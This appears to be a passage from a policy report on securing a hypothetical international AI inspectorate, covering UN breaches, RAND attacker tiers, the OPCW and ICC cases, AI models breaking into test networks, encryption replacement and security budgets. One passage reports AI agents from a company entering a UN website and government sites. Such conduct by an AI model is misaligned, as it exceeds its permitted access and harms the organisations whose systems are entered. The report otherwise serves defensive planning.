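Organizations also reported stopping thousands of incidents a month. This could mean that their defences worked well, but they can count only the attacks they notice. The inspectors rightly refused to infer low risk from the reported impact, and a simple calculation supports them.

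If a body detects 20% of the intrusions into its systems and recorded two last year, it probably suffered about ten. With such small numbers, the true figure could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 20. A clean record would not be very reassuring either, because if there had been five intrusions, the body would have had about a one in three chance of detecting none of them.

Now suppose that the body gets a larger security budget. It fixes some old flaws, which reduces the number of intrusions from ten to eight, and hires people to watch its systems, who detect 75% of them:

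| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 10 | 8 |
| Share detected | 20% | 75% |
| Intrusions recorded | 2 | 6 |
| Intrusions undetected | 8 | 2 |

The number of undetected intruders has fallen from eight to two, but a governing body that saw only the recorded intrusions would think the problem had tripled since it approved the money. If it judged the security chief by the number of recorded incidents, it would reward the chief for not looking for intruders.

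An organization can estimate what share of intrusions it detects by hiring experts to attempt break-ins without warning its defenders. If the defenders notice three of 15 attempts, the detection rate is probably around 20%. A governing body could also ask how long each known intruder had been inside and whether the organization's own staff or an outsider discovered the intrusion. It would learn more about the organization's defences from these answers than from the number of incidents.

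Detection rates also vary with the type of attacker. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, while a spy tries to stay hidden. Suppose ten criminals and ten spies break into an organization that detects half of the criminals but only 5% of the spies. It will record about five criminals and probably one spy or none. Its managers may then conclude that spies have little interest in it and spend little on defending against them.

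UN organizations appear to attract spies. They confirmed to the inspectors that "advanced persistent threats" were a significant problem. In these attacks, an intruder breaks in, watches quietly and acts later, which takes skill and resources normally associated with states. The inspectors also warned that an intrusion that begins with a deceived employee can go unnoticed for years.

Past incidents are also a poor guide to new threats. When the inspectors wrote, most UN organizations had avoided ransomware, and the organizations firmly opposed paying criminals. Three years later, a ransomware attack hit the UN Development Programme (Greig, 2026, *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*).

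### ICAO and the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna

In November 2016 an analyst at the American defence company Lockheed Martin warned ICAO that intruders had taken control of some of its servers. The intruders were using the servers for a "watering hole" attack, which infects the computers of people who visit a website they trust. Aviation officials from many governments use ICAO's website, so a break-in at one fairly small agency could have given the intruders access to much larger targets.

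The public learned of the attack more than two years later, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC obtained internal documents. CBC reported that ICAO had tried to cover up the attack, while ICAO said the report greatly exaggerated its severity. However serious the damage was, other governments and companies that used the website had a strong interest in a prompt warning.

ICAO disclosed a later theft much faster. In January 2025 a hacker published records from its recruitment system, and within days ICAO confirmed that the leak involved about 42,000 job application records. It later put the number of people affected at 11,929. But the hacker had already made the theft public, so the quick response does not show that ICAO would have been as open about a theft nobody else knew about.

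The attack on the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna began in July 2019. The intruders used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software for which the company had already issued a fix, and compromised dozens of servers, including some at the UN human rights office. UN technicians raised the alarm internally at the end of August, about six weeks after the attack began. The UN did not publicly confirm the attack until January 2020, after the news outlet The New Humanitarian had obtained an internal report.

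In the meantime the UN had told staff to change their passwords without saying there had been a breach. A spokesman said the two offices had decided not to disclose the incident publicly because they could not determine its exact nature and scope. This is a bad rule for disclosure because skilled intruders often delete the logs that would reveal what they did. An organization that waits until it knows the full scope may never disclose the most serious attacks.

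Installing an available update could have prevented this intrusion. The Secretariat's unfinished security work, which the UN Board of Auditors linked to the Vienna breach, may also have worsened the damage. The case is evidence of the need for basic cybersecurity capacity, with staff who know what software they have and update it on time.

### Aid recipients and refugees

More than 2 million people in Gaza have registered online with the World Food Programme (WFP) for food and cash assistance. On 14 May 2026, intruders gained access to data on about 600,000 households, including names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations. WFP told aid recipients on Telegram on 31 May, 17 days later. Goldberg and Loy report these details from WFP's statements in *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*.

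WFP shut down the registration system and said the breach did not affect its other databases. It told people they would continue to receive aid without registering again, and warned them about impostors and suspicious links. But it did not publish the number of households. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that number became known when WFP answered a journalist's questions.

An anonymous whistleblower gave Goldberg and Loy a more troubling account. It can be set out in order:

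1. Two days before the breach, an independent expert warned WFP about weaknesses in the registration system.
2. WFP's Palestine office passed the warning to headquarters in Rome.
3. The security team there replied that it had fixed the problem.
4. Intruders broke in on the same day, and WFP noticed a day or two later.

If this is right, WFP waited about 15 days after discovering the breach before it told the people affected. The whistleblower also claimed that WFP had made no clear effort by then to assess the danger to them. WFP confirmed the date of the attack but said it could not answer other specific questions about the timeline, so the account rests on a single source. It is also unclear from the account whether the intruders used the weakness the expert had reported or a different one.

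A large organization can have good procedures at headquarters and still leave a gap in one country office. WFP had told the inspectors that continuous checking for software flaws was one of its good practices, and that may have been true of most of its systems. But a 2022 audit of its Palestine operations found that WFP had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data there, because it lacked technical staff.

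Seventeen days is a long time for people in a war zone when a stranger may know where they are. A Gazan aid worker told Goldberg and Loy that such data could be used to track people down. Aaron Martin, a data protection researcher at the University of Virginia, said WFP had to tell the people affected but wondered what they could do with the information "besides freak out". A family living in a tent may have nowhere else to go, which limits the value of even a prompt warning and strengthens the case for collecting less data. In a joint statement, *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026), civil society groups condemned the attack and called on WFP to protect those affected.

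UNHCR announced another large breach on 4 December 2026. Intruders had used a flaw in its Integrated Refugee Health Information System, which helps it monitor health and nutrition and respond to disease outbreaks. UNHCR said that the breach exposed the personal information of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including Bangladesh and Tanzania. The exposed data included health information about 140,000 of them.

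UNHCR gave the number of victims but, according to Greig, did not say when the attack took place, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took to discover or announce the breach. It set up a website where people can contact it and follow the investigation, and said it would inform and support those affected. WFP had given the date of its attack but left it to a journalist to report the number of victims. A common rule could require every organization to publish both the date and the number of victims, as neither would help another attacker.

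UNHCR had persuaded its governing body to fund cybersecurity, and in 2020 it was one of the three largest buyers of UNICC's security services, so it is not an obvious example of neglect. The breach may mean that this spending was too small or did not cover the health system. It may also mean that UNHCR detected a theft that a poorer agency would have missed. The announcement alone does not show which explanation is right.

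### Who was responsible

The 2016 attack on ICAO is the only one of these with a well-known public link to a state. The documents that CBC obtained identified the likely attacker as Emissary Panda, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. The investigators' assessment falls short of proof because one group can copy another's tools.

The attackers in Geneva and Vienna remain unknown. Some outside experts suspected espionage, because the intruders were skilled and did not seem to be after money. The hacker who published ICAO's recruitment records used an alias, which does not show whether they acted alone. When WFP confirmed its breach, nobody had claimed responsibility, and UNHCR said it did not know who had attacked its health system.

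Attackers listed as unknown cannot be presumed to be criminals, because the choice of target is weak evidence of who they are. A government might want to know where particular families in Gaza live or which refugees have received treatment, but a fraudster could use the same details to deceive people. UN organizations seldom try to trace their attackers, so better evidence may never appear. The attacker's identity matters little for most purposes, because a software flaw needs fixing whoever used it. It matters more when an organization has to judge the danger to people whose data it has lost or decide which governments to brief.

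In a case from September 2026, independent researchers found that AI agents belonging to OpenAI had entered a UN website, after similar incidents on government sites in the United States and Australia. The Wall Street Journal reported the finding, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). An AI agent is a program that can carry out a series of actions on its own, such as browsing websites and running code. The case does not fit any of the six types of attacker in the review.

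This second-hand account does not establish how the agents got in, how long they went unnoticed or whether they reached anything confidential. Many organizations keep their public websites separate from their internal files, so the harm may have been slight. The account attributes the intrusion to a company's software and does not link a state to it. But software can break in without a person having chosen the target, so the attacker's motive is a less useful guide to what might happen next.

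An AI inspectorate would have particular reason to prepare for this, since the companies it inspected would run the most capable agents. Its agreements with them could require each company to report any entry by its agents into the inspectorate's systems as soon as the company discovered it, and to hand over the agents' activity logs. The inspectorate would then not have to reconstruct what the agents had done from its own incomplete records.

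## What withstanding a top-tier state would mean

An AI inspectorate might have to withstand the world's best-equipped intelligence services. Whether it could do so depends on what those services can do and on what "withstand" means.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND (2024), an American research institute, drew up a scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers were asking how AI companies could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities. They sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind a single operation:

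| Category | People | Budget, up to | Time | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | $10,000 | Several weeks | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | $1 million | Several months | Criminal groups and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
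| 4 | 100 specialists | $10 million | A year | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Years | The most capable states, against their highest-priority targets |

The budget rises a hundredfold between categories 4 and 5, to $1 billion, which is more than twice the IAEA's entire approved budget for 2023. Few states could pay for an operation of that size often. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND, so even the United States could probably run only a few at once.

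A top-tier state intruder, which falls in category 5, is one of the few services that can spend very large sums, exploit unknown flaws, recruit insiders and gain physical access against a single priority target. The same service can fall in category 4 or 5, depending on how badly it wants what the target has. RAND estimated that the leading states could each carry out category 4 operations more than 100 times a year, but there are only a handful of category 5 operations.

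Each category has a matching security level. A level 1 system can probably stop category 1 attacks, and so on up the scale, but RAND's confidence falls towards the top. A level 4 system "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading states. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", so even the highest level does not guarantee keeping every attacker out.

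RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts rated how feasible 38 attack methods were for each category, and they agreed much more about categories 1 to 3 than about 4 and 5. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore least certain at the level that matters most to an inspectorate. RAND thought the scale was more likely to underestimate the threat than exaggerate it.

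The budgets can also mislead because a state can reuse its tools. If it spends $500,000 to find a flaw in a web browser and uses it against 50 targets, the flaw costs $10,000 per target. At that price, the state might attack an inspectorate that it would not have spent $500,000 to attack.

### Later work on the highest level

RAND has not revised these figures. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker categories unchanged and applies them to the know-how behind AI models rather than to the weights. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it sits in documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in a short conversation. The paper lists 44 attack methods, six of them specific to know-how. The experts consulted for it worried most about human methods, such as bribery, planted job candidates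 and careless talk.

Their main defence is compartmentalization, which means each person and computer holds only the part of a secret needed for the work. At the top two levels they added isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expected such measures to change how an organization works, and thought some might be impossible without a government's help.

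Others are trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies can build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version that focuses on requirements with long lead times, so that companies could still reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. A related task force has brought together more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

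The task force describes level 5 security as "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". This is a stronger claim than RAND's, which is that such security "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations. The difference may only be loose wording, but anyone drafting rules for an inspectorate should keep RAND's version, because nobody has demonstrated the level of security the task force describes.

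Much of this work assumes a friendly government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the powers that level 5 requires, and that companies will spend too little because most of the benefit goes to society. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to secure American AI systems. An American company can ask Washington for help against foreign spies, but an international inspectorate would be backed by many governments, some of which might be spying on it.

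### What carries over to an inspectorate

RAND's attacker categories apply almost entirely to an inspectorate, because they describe the attacker rather than the target. Most of the attack methods apply too. But RAND made three assumptions about what companies were protecting that do not fit an inspectorate.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice or block. If a company limits an outgoing connection to one megabit per second, an intruder would need about three months to copy one terabyte. A list of 40 confidential sources might take up 10 kilobytes, which the same connection would carry in less than a tenth of a second. An intruder could also photograph or memorize the list. In this respect an inspectorate's secrets are more like know-how than weights, so the 2026 report is the better guide.

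RAND also assumed that a company has to keep its models online for customers. An inspectorate has no customers who need round-the-clock access to its unpublished findings, so it could isolate those findings much more strictly.

Finally, RAND considered only theft and copying. It acknowledged that integrity and availability also matter, and an inspectorate would have to protect them too.

RAND warns that an organization has a significantly harder task defending itself if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. This is especially relevant to an AI inspectorate. Its host country would control the streets, the telephone lines and often the cleaners' work permits, so choosing a host is a security decision as well as a diplomatic one.

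### Four meanings of "withstand"

An inspectorate could be said to withstand an intruder in four senses:

1. It keeps the intruder out.
2. It notices the intruder quickly.
3. It makes entry cost more than the intruder gains.
4. It keeps working, and other people still trust its findings, after a breach.

A body can fail to prevent a break-in but still succeed in detecting it quickly, for example within an hour.

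The case against ever achieving the first runs as follows:

1. A connected organization receives messages and files from outsiders and runs software that other people wrote.
2. Some of that software has flaws that nobody has reported, and a top-tier service can find or buy them.
3. The service can try many routes over several years, and only one has to work.
4. So it will eventually get in.

RAND grouped the methods of attack it identified into nine types. Suppose that a very good security team has a 95% chance of stopping a determined attempt of each type, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of stopping all nine is about 63%. If a state tries all nine every year, the team has about a 1% chance of lasting a decade without a breach.

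An inspectorate could not credibly promise to keep a top-tier intelligence service out of its ordinary office network. RAND's examples of severe breaches include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. State-sponsored attackers have also used previously unknown flaws to break into EU bodies, despite the EU's common cybersecurity rules.

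Supporters of isolation can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because the first step does not apply to a computer that is not connected to any outside network. To reach such a computer, an intelligence service normally has to get a person or an object into the building. That takes more planning than a remote attack and puts its officers at risk of arrest. In the example above, isolation that removed four of the nine routes would cut the yearly risk from about 37% to 23%.

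That is a real improvement, but it does not make a system safe. Iran's nuclear programme is also on RAND's list of victims, although its enrichment plant was cut off from the internet. An inspectorate also has to bring in data from the sites it visits, and an intruder could exploit each transfer. It could reasonably hope to protect a small isolated archive against most attempts if few people used it and staff checked everything that went in. It could not run its email, travel bookings and payroll this way.

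A small archive could also withstand a top-tier state in the second sense, by noticing an intrusion quickly. If only six people may open the archive, and only from one room, almost any other activity is suspicious, whereas in an office of 2,000 people an intruder's activity is easily lost among millions of ordinary actions. The staff can also plant false files that nobody has a reason to open, and investigate whenever someone does. But according to RAND, most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. Even quick detection would come too late to stop someone copying a list of names, which takes a fraction of a second, though it would let the inspectorate warn the people on the list.

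Withstanding a top-tier state in the third sense looks hopeless if cost means only money. A state hiding an illegal data centre worth $10 billion could easily justify spending $100 million to learn what the inspectors know, and no inspectorate could make every route into its systems cost that much.

An inspectorate has more control over what an intruder gains than over whether one gets in. If inspectors spend six months on a finding before telling the state concerned, a spy who reads the draft can give that state up to six months to move chips or prepare excuses. Presenting the evidence after two weeks cuts that warning to two weeks at most. Deleting raw data when it is no longer needed and examining models on the developer's premises also reduce what a spy can steal. These measures cost little, but faster findings may contain more mistakes.

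The fourth sense depends least on the intruder's skill. An inspectorate could compute a short code, or "fingerprint", from each finding on the day it was made. Changing even one character of the finding would produce a different fingerprint. If several member states hold copies of the fingerprints, an intruder who alters a finding cannot also alter all the copies, and anyone can check whether the finding is genuine. Backups never connected to the main network would let the inspectors continue working if an intruder destroyed their systems.

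Trust in the inspectors' findings may be harder to preserve than the data. A state accused of a violation could point to any known breach and claim that someone had forged the evidence. Cryptographic fingerprints would rebut that claim only if the intruder had not altered the measurements before the inspectors recorded them. For the most important findings, two teams should therefore measure separately with different equipment.

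The fourth sense should be a minimum requirement for any inspectorate, because it is achievable and it protects the accuracy of the findings. It does not help a confidential source whose name has leaked, so the inspectorate has to keep intruders away from sources' identities entirely. The surest way is to store as little identifying information as possible. An inspector may need to know that a source works at a particular data centre, but the central archive may not need the source's name.

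### The chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is one of the closest existing parallels to an AI inspectorate. In April 2018 it was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. It was also due to examine a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. Russia denied involvement in the Salisbury poisoning.

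That month four Russian agents travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that on 11 April they hired a car and scouted the area around the OPCW's headquarters while Dutch intelligence watched them. They parked at the hotel next door and tried to break into the OPCW's systems from there. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The ministry identified them as a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

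The intruders did not breach the OPCW's security, according to the head of Dutch military intelligence (DutchNews.nl, 2018). But most of the credit belongs to the host country, whose officers detected and stopped the attempt. The OPCW (2018) noted that the Netherlands was responsible for protecting its headquarters. Dutch officials briefed the OPCW's Director-General on 4 October, the day they made the operation public and almost six months after they stopped it. If that was the first the OPCW had heard of it, its own security staff had been unaware of a serious attempt on their systems for all that time.

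The Netherlands also expelled and exposed the agents, which the Dutch defence minister called an "unambiguous message" to Russia, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*. An inspectorate could not do this on its own, because it has no police and cannot expel anyone. It is unclear whether exposure deterred later attempts. The GRU unit responsible apparently considered the risk of being caught acceptable. The British government said the unit had sent officers around the world for similar operations, and that one of the four agents had targeted the investigation into the downing of flight MH17.

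The case offers some support for isolation, since a service that could easily have read the OPCW's files from Moscow would have had less reason to send four people. But the GRU may have tried every route at once. The OPCW also reported that hostile activity against its systems had increased since early 2018, and a successful attempt might still be secret.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, prosecutes individuals for war crimes and other serious crimes. It is not part of the UN, but it holds the names of witnesses and evidence against powerful people. In September 2023 the Court said it had detected unusual activity in its information systems. The next month it called this a targeted and sophisticated attack aimed at espionage, and said it could not yet confirm who was responsible. At the end of June 2025 it announced a second sophisticated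 and targeted incident, which it said it had discovered quickly and contained.

| Sense of "withstand" | OPCW, 2018 | Court, 2023 | Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the intruder out | Succeeded, thanks to the host country | Failed | Probably failed, at least briefly |
| Notice quickly | Succeeded, thanks to the host country | Unclear, because the Court announced when it noticed but not when the attack began | Succeeded, by the Court's own account |
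| Make entry cost more than it yields | Unclear; the agents were exposed and gained nothing in The Hague | Unclear | Unclear |
| Keep working and stay trusted | Not tested | Kept working; effect on trust unknown | Kept working; effect on trust unknown |

The Court may have become better at detecting intruders between 2023 and 2025, but the only evidence is its own account. An inspectorate could realistically aim for that kind of improvement. The second attack also suggests that the Court remained a target for spies after the first, although nobody has shown publicly that the same state was behind both.

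Trust is the hardest entry to fill in. Anyone can see that the Court continued to hold hearings, but no public record would show that a witness had quietly decided not to come forward.

The Court also faced a threat from human espionage, which the host country again detected. In 2022 the Dutch intelligence service announced that it had stopped a GRU officer with a false Brazilian identity from starting work there as an intern. A valid pass would have let him bypass many of the Court's technical defences.

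### What AI does to the scale

RAND measured attackers mainly by people, money and time. AI agents can now do some of the work that once required skilled people, at a very low price.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them try to break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

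AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models found their own routes and broke in without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

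| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Although twelve runs is a small sample, luck is unlikely to explain the result. A model with a true success rate of 75% under these conditions would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

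The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. No defenders were watching the network, so the models did not need to avoid detection. A setup error also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the first sense of "withstand", and very little evidence about whether an alert team would have noticed the intruder.

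Even so, such runs are cheap. At the median cost, a category 1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five of them, and a category 4 budget of $10 million for nearly 60,000. A hobbyist with a few days to spare ranks as the weakest attacker on the scale, but with an unrestricted model of this quality could attempt things that used to require a professional team.

Most hobbyists do not have one, because the public versions of these models have safeguards. Safeguards are a weaker barrier on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's older range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and they cost a fraction as much. If that gap holds, they might solve a network like Zero Energy by mid-2027. This date is only a rough guess, because AISI has cautioned that past gaps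 do not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

One could defend RAND's scale on the grounds that it compares operations to a number of people and does not require that many people to take part. Any attacker with enough capable agents is "comparable to" 100 specialists and belongs in category 4. On this reading, the categories and security levels still hold, but many more attackers move into the higher categories. The dollar figures would need regular revision. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since surpassed that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Doubling every 4.7 months amounts to almost sixfold growth in a year.

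The top category still differs from the rest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. An AI agent also cannot park a car outside a headquarters, start work as an intern or order a telephone company to intercept calls. These abilities, along with knowledge of the best flaws that others have not found, may come to define a top-tier service more than the size of its staff.

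That margin may shrink. OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI considered its own results consistent with the rating.

For an inspectorate, the change probably matters most in the middle of the scale. RAND assumed that top-priority operations would be rare because each needs many experts. If agents do most of the digital work, a leading service could make a much greater effort against many more targets, and a small inspectorate could no longer hope to be too unimportant to be one of them.

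### What the same tools give defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an inspectorate could have a model attack a copy of its network every week for less than $9,000 a year, not counting the wages of the people who fix what it finds. Until recently, most organizations could afford such a test perhaps once a year. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, advise leaders to make sure their protections will work during a real incident, and regular tests would follow that advice.

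Software companies are already using AI in this way. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Each fix removes a flaw that a spy might have been saving for later use. But it also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so an organization that installs updates slowly may be worse off.

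An NCSC official argued in September that AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is plausible because an attacker whose agent crashes a server by mistake loses only a few dollars, whereas an organization whose defensive agent wrongly locks 500 employees out of their accounts may lose a day's work. A person therefore usually has to approve what a defender's agent does. An isolated archive with six users is an exception. Its managers could let software shut everything down at the first sign of trouble, because a false alarm would inconvenience so few people.

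The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. None used new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), so prompt updates and a second login step should still stop many of them. These measures would not stop a top-tier state's service, but they would give a small security team more time to defend against one.

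The best models for testing an inspectorate's defences belong to the companies it would inspect. If it used them through the companies' servers, it might show those companies where its network was weak. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be some months behind the best ones, or ask a public institute such as AISI to do the testing. The institute would get better results, but the testing would reveal the weaknesses to a government.

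### Encryption that can be replaced

An inspectorate would rely on encryption whenever inspectors sent results home or stored them on a laptop. Events in late 2026 are a reason for it not to depend on any single method.

On 30 November Anthropic published results from one of its unreleased models on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The most important result is a faster quantum attack on some mathematical problems of the kind these methods rely on. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the two main American standards based on lattices. It expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident in them.

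Separate, unpublished research found weaknesses in encryption already in use. The findings led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, and neither could an inspectorate.

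The inspectorate should plan to replace its encryption at short notice. It would need a list of which systems use each encryption method, software that can switch methods without a complete rebuild, and contracts that require suppliers to provide the change. It could encrypt its most sensitive files twice, using unrelated methods, so that an intruder would have to break both.

Replacing an encryption method protects only what the inspectorate encrypts afterwards. A state can copy encrypted files today and keep them until it can read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years, the data is at risk when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. A draft finding that will be public in six months is fairly safe. If a source's name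 must stay secret for 30 years and replacement takes three, the old method has to last 33 years, which nobody can guarantee. The inspectorate should therefore avoid sending such names over any network, even in encrypted form.

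## An adequate budget for an AI inspectorate

An AI inspectorate could set its security budget as a share of its IT spending, add up the cost of the security tasks it needs done, or base the budget on the harm a breach would cause. These methods can produce budgets that differ by a factor of ten for the same organization.

The hypothetical inspectorate in this section has 300 staff and a budget of $150 million a year, roughly the size of the organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. Its headquarters is in an expensive city. Top-tier intelligence services want to read its files, which include findings and information about sources but no copies of AI models. The calculations below assume a euro is worth $1.15.

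### A share of IT spending

The International Criminal Court (ICC) offers a guide to how much such a body might spend on IT. According to the ICC's *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025), the Court's member states froze its recurrent IT costs at €17.5 million a year, about 9% of its 2025 budget excluding the loan for its building. At the same rate, the inspectorate would spend $13.5 million a year on IT.

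The table applies the supposed industry average for security (7% of IT spending) and the EU's indicative target (10%) to three levels of IT spending:

| IT share of the whole budget | IT spending | Security at 7% | Security at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $9 million | $0.63 million | $0.9 million |
| 9% | $13.5 million | $0.95 million | $1.35 million |
| 15% | $22.5 million | $1.6 million | $2.25 million |

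A governing body can easily calculate a security budget as a percentage of IT spending and compare it with those of other organizations, but the result depends on the price of IT rather than the threat of attack. Under a 10% rule, saving $3 million by cancelling a database would cut the inspectorate's security budget by $300,000, although it would face as many attackers as before.

### Adding up the tasks

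Most of the cost of security is staff, especially those who monitor systems. A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works about 1,650 of them after holidays, illness and training. Staffing one post day and night therefore takes 5.3 people, and staffing two takes 11, rounded up. With two people on duty, one can investigate an alert while the other keeps monitoring.

Published figures from the ICC and UNICC help to estimate what these people would cost. The ICC's staff costs are €140 million, about 73% of its regular budget, which averages about $106,000 for each of 1,518 people. That average is too low for a security specialist because the headcount includes interns. UNICC's budget is about $189,000 a year for each of its 687 personnel, but this also covers equipment and other costs. It is reasonable to assume $180,000 a year for an experienced specialist in an expensive city, including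 pension, allowances and training. Guards might cost $90,000 each.

At that price, the 11 people on watch would cost $1.98 million a year. That is more than the whole $1.35 million security budget in the middle row above, and it doesn't include tools, locks or anyone to repair the damage after an attack.

The next table adds the other tasks. The prices of rooms, equipment and outside services are assumptions, to be replaced with supplier quotes where available.

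| Task | Assumptions | Set-up, $ million | Yearly, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 11 people; a $2 million system, replaced every five years; $1.5 million a year for software and log storage | 2.0 | 3.88 |
| Responding to incidents | 4 people | – | 0.72 |
| Attacking its own systems | 3 testers; one large outside exercise a year for $1 million | – | 1.54 |
| Vetting | 4 people; checks on 300 staff and 100 contractors at $5,000 each, repeated every five years | 2.0 | 1.12 |
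| Isolated rooms | 500 square metres at $10,000 each; 5% a year for upkeep | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Isolated networks | 6 engineers; $4 million of equipment, replaced every five years | 4.0 | 1.88 |
| Checked hardware | 2 people; $2 million for spare machines and a laboratory, replaced every five years | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| Inspectors' field equipment | 1 person; 60 kits at $25,000, replaced every three years | 1.5 | 0.68 |
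| Protection against physical entry | 11 guards; $3 million of doors, barriers and alarms; 5% a year for upkeep | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| Management and training | The CISO and one other person | – | 0.36 |
| Reserve for overruns | 20% of set-up costs | 3.9 | – |
| **Total** | **33 specialists and 11 guards, all among the 300 staff** | **23.4** | **12.33** |

The yearly total is about 8% of the inspectorate's budget. Over ten years the inspectorate would spend about $147 million on security, only 16% of it on set-up.

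### What the money would buy

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues illustrates what an isolated room involves. It adapts American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and all equipment inside must use cables. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and they must escort any visitor.

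The inspectorate might save much of the $1 million a year for guards if its staff locked away all secret papers each evening. Under the standard, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret papers are left out in the room, so they practically have to be in the building. They have 15 minutes if staff lock the papers in approved containers when they leave, so a patrol based nearby might be enough.

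Isolated networks need engineers because data still has to get in. Under the draft standard, all outside data goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it and a person reviews anything suspicious. Suppose the inspectors make 200 visits a year, close to the 210 industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2026. If the data from each visit takes one day to screen, screening would occupy one of the six engineers nearly full-time.

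The hardware team would buy computers from several suppliers and check them for counterfeit parts and tampering. It would also check the field kits when they come back. A laptop that has spent a night in a hotel near a data centre should never connect directly to the archive.

The budget also has to allow for empty posts. The ICC had a vacancy rate of 16% at the end of 2024. At that rate, the inspectorate's watch staff would fall from 11 to about nine, and only one person would be on duty instead of two for about a quarter of the year. The inspectorate could plan for 13 people to have 11, which would add $360,000 a year.

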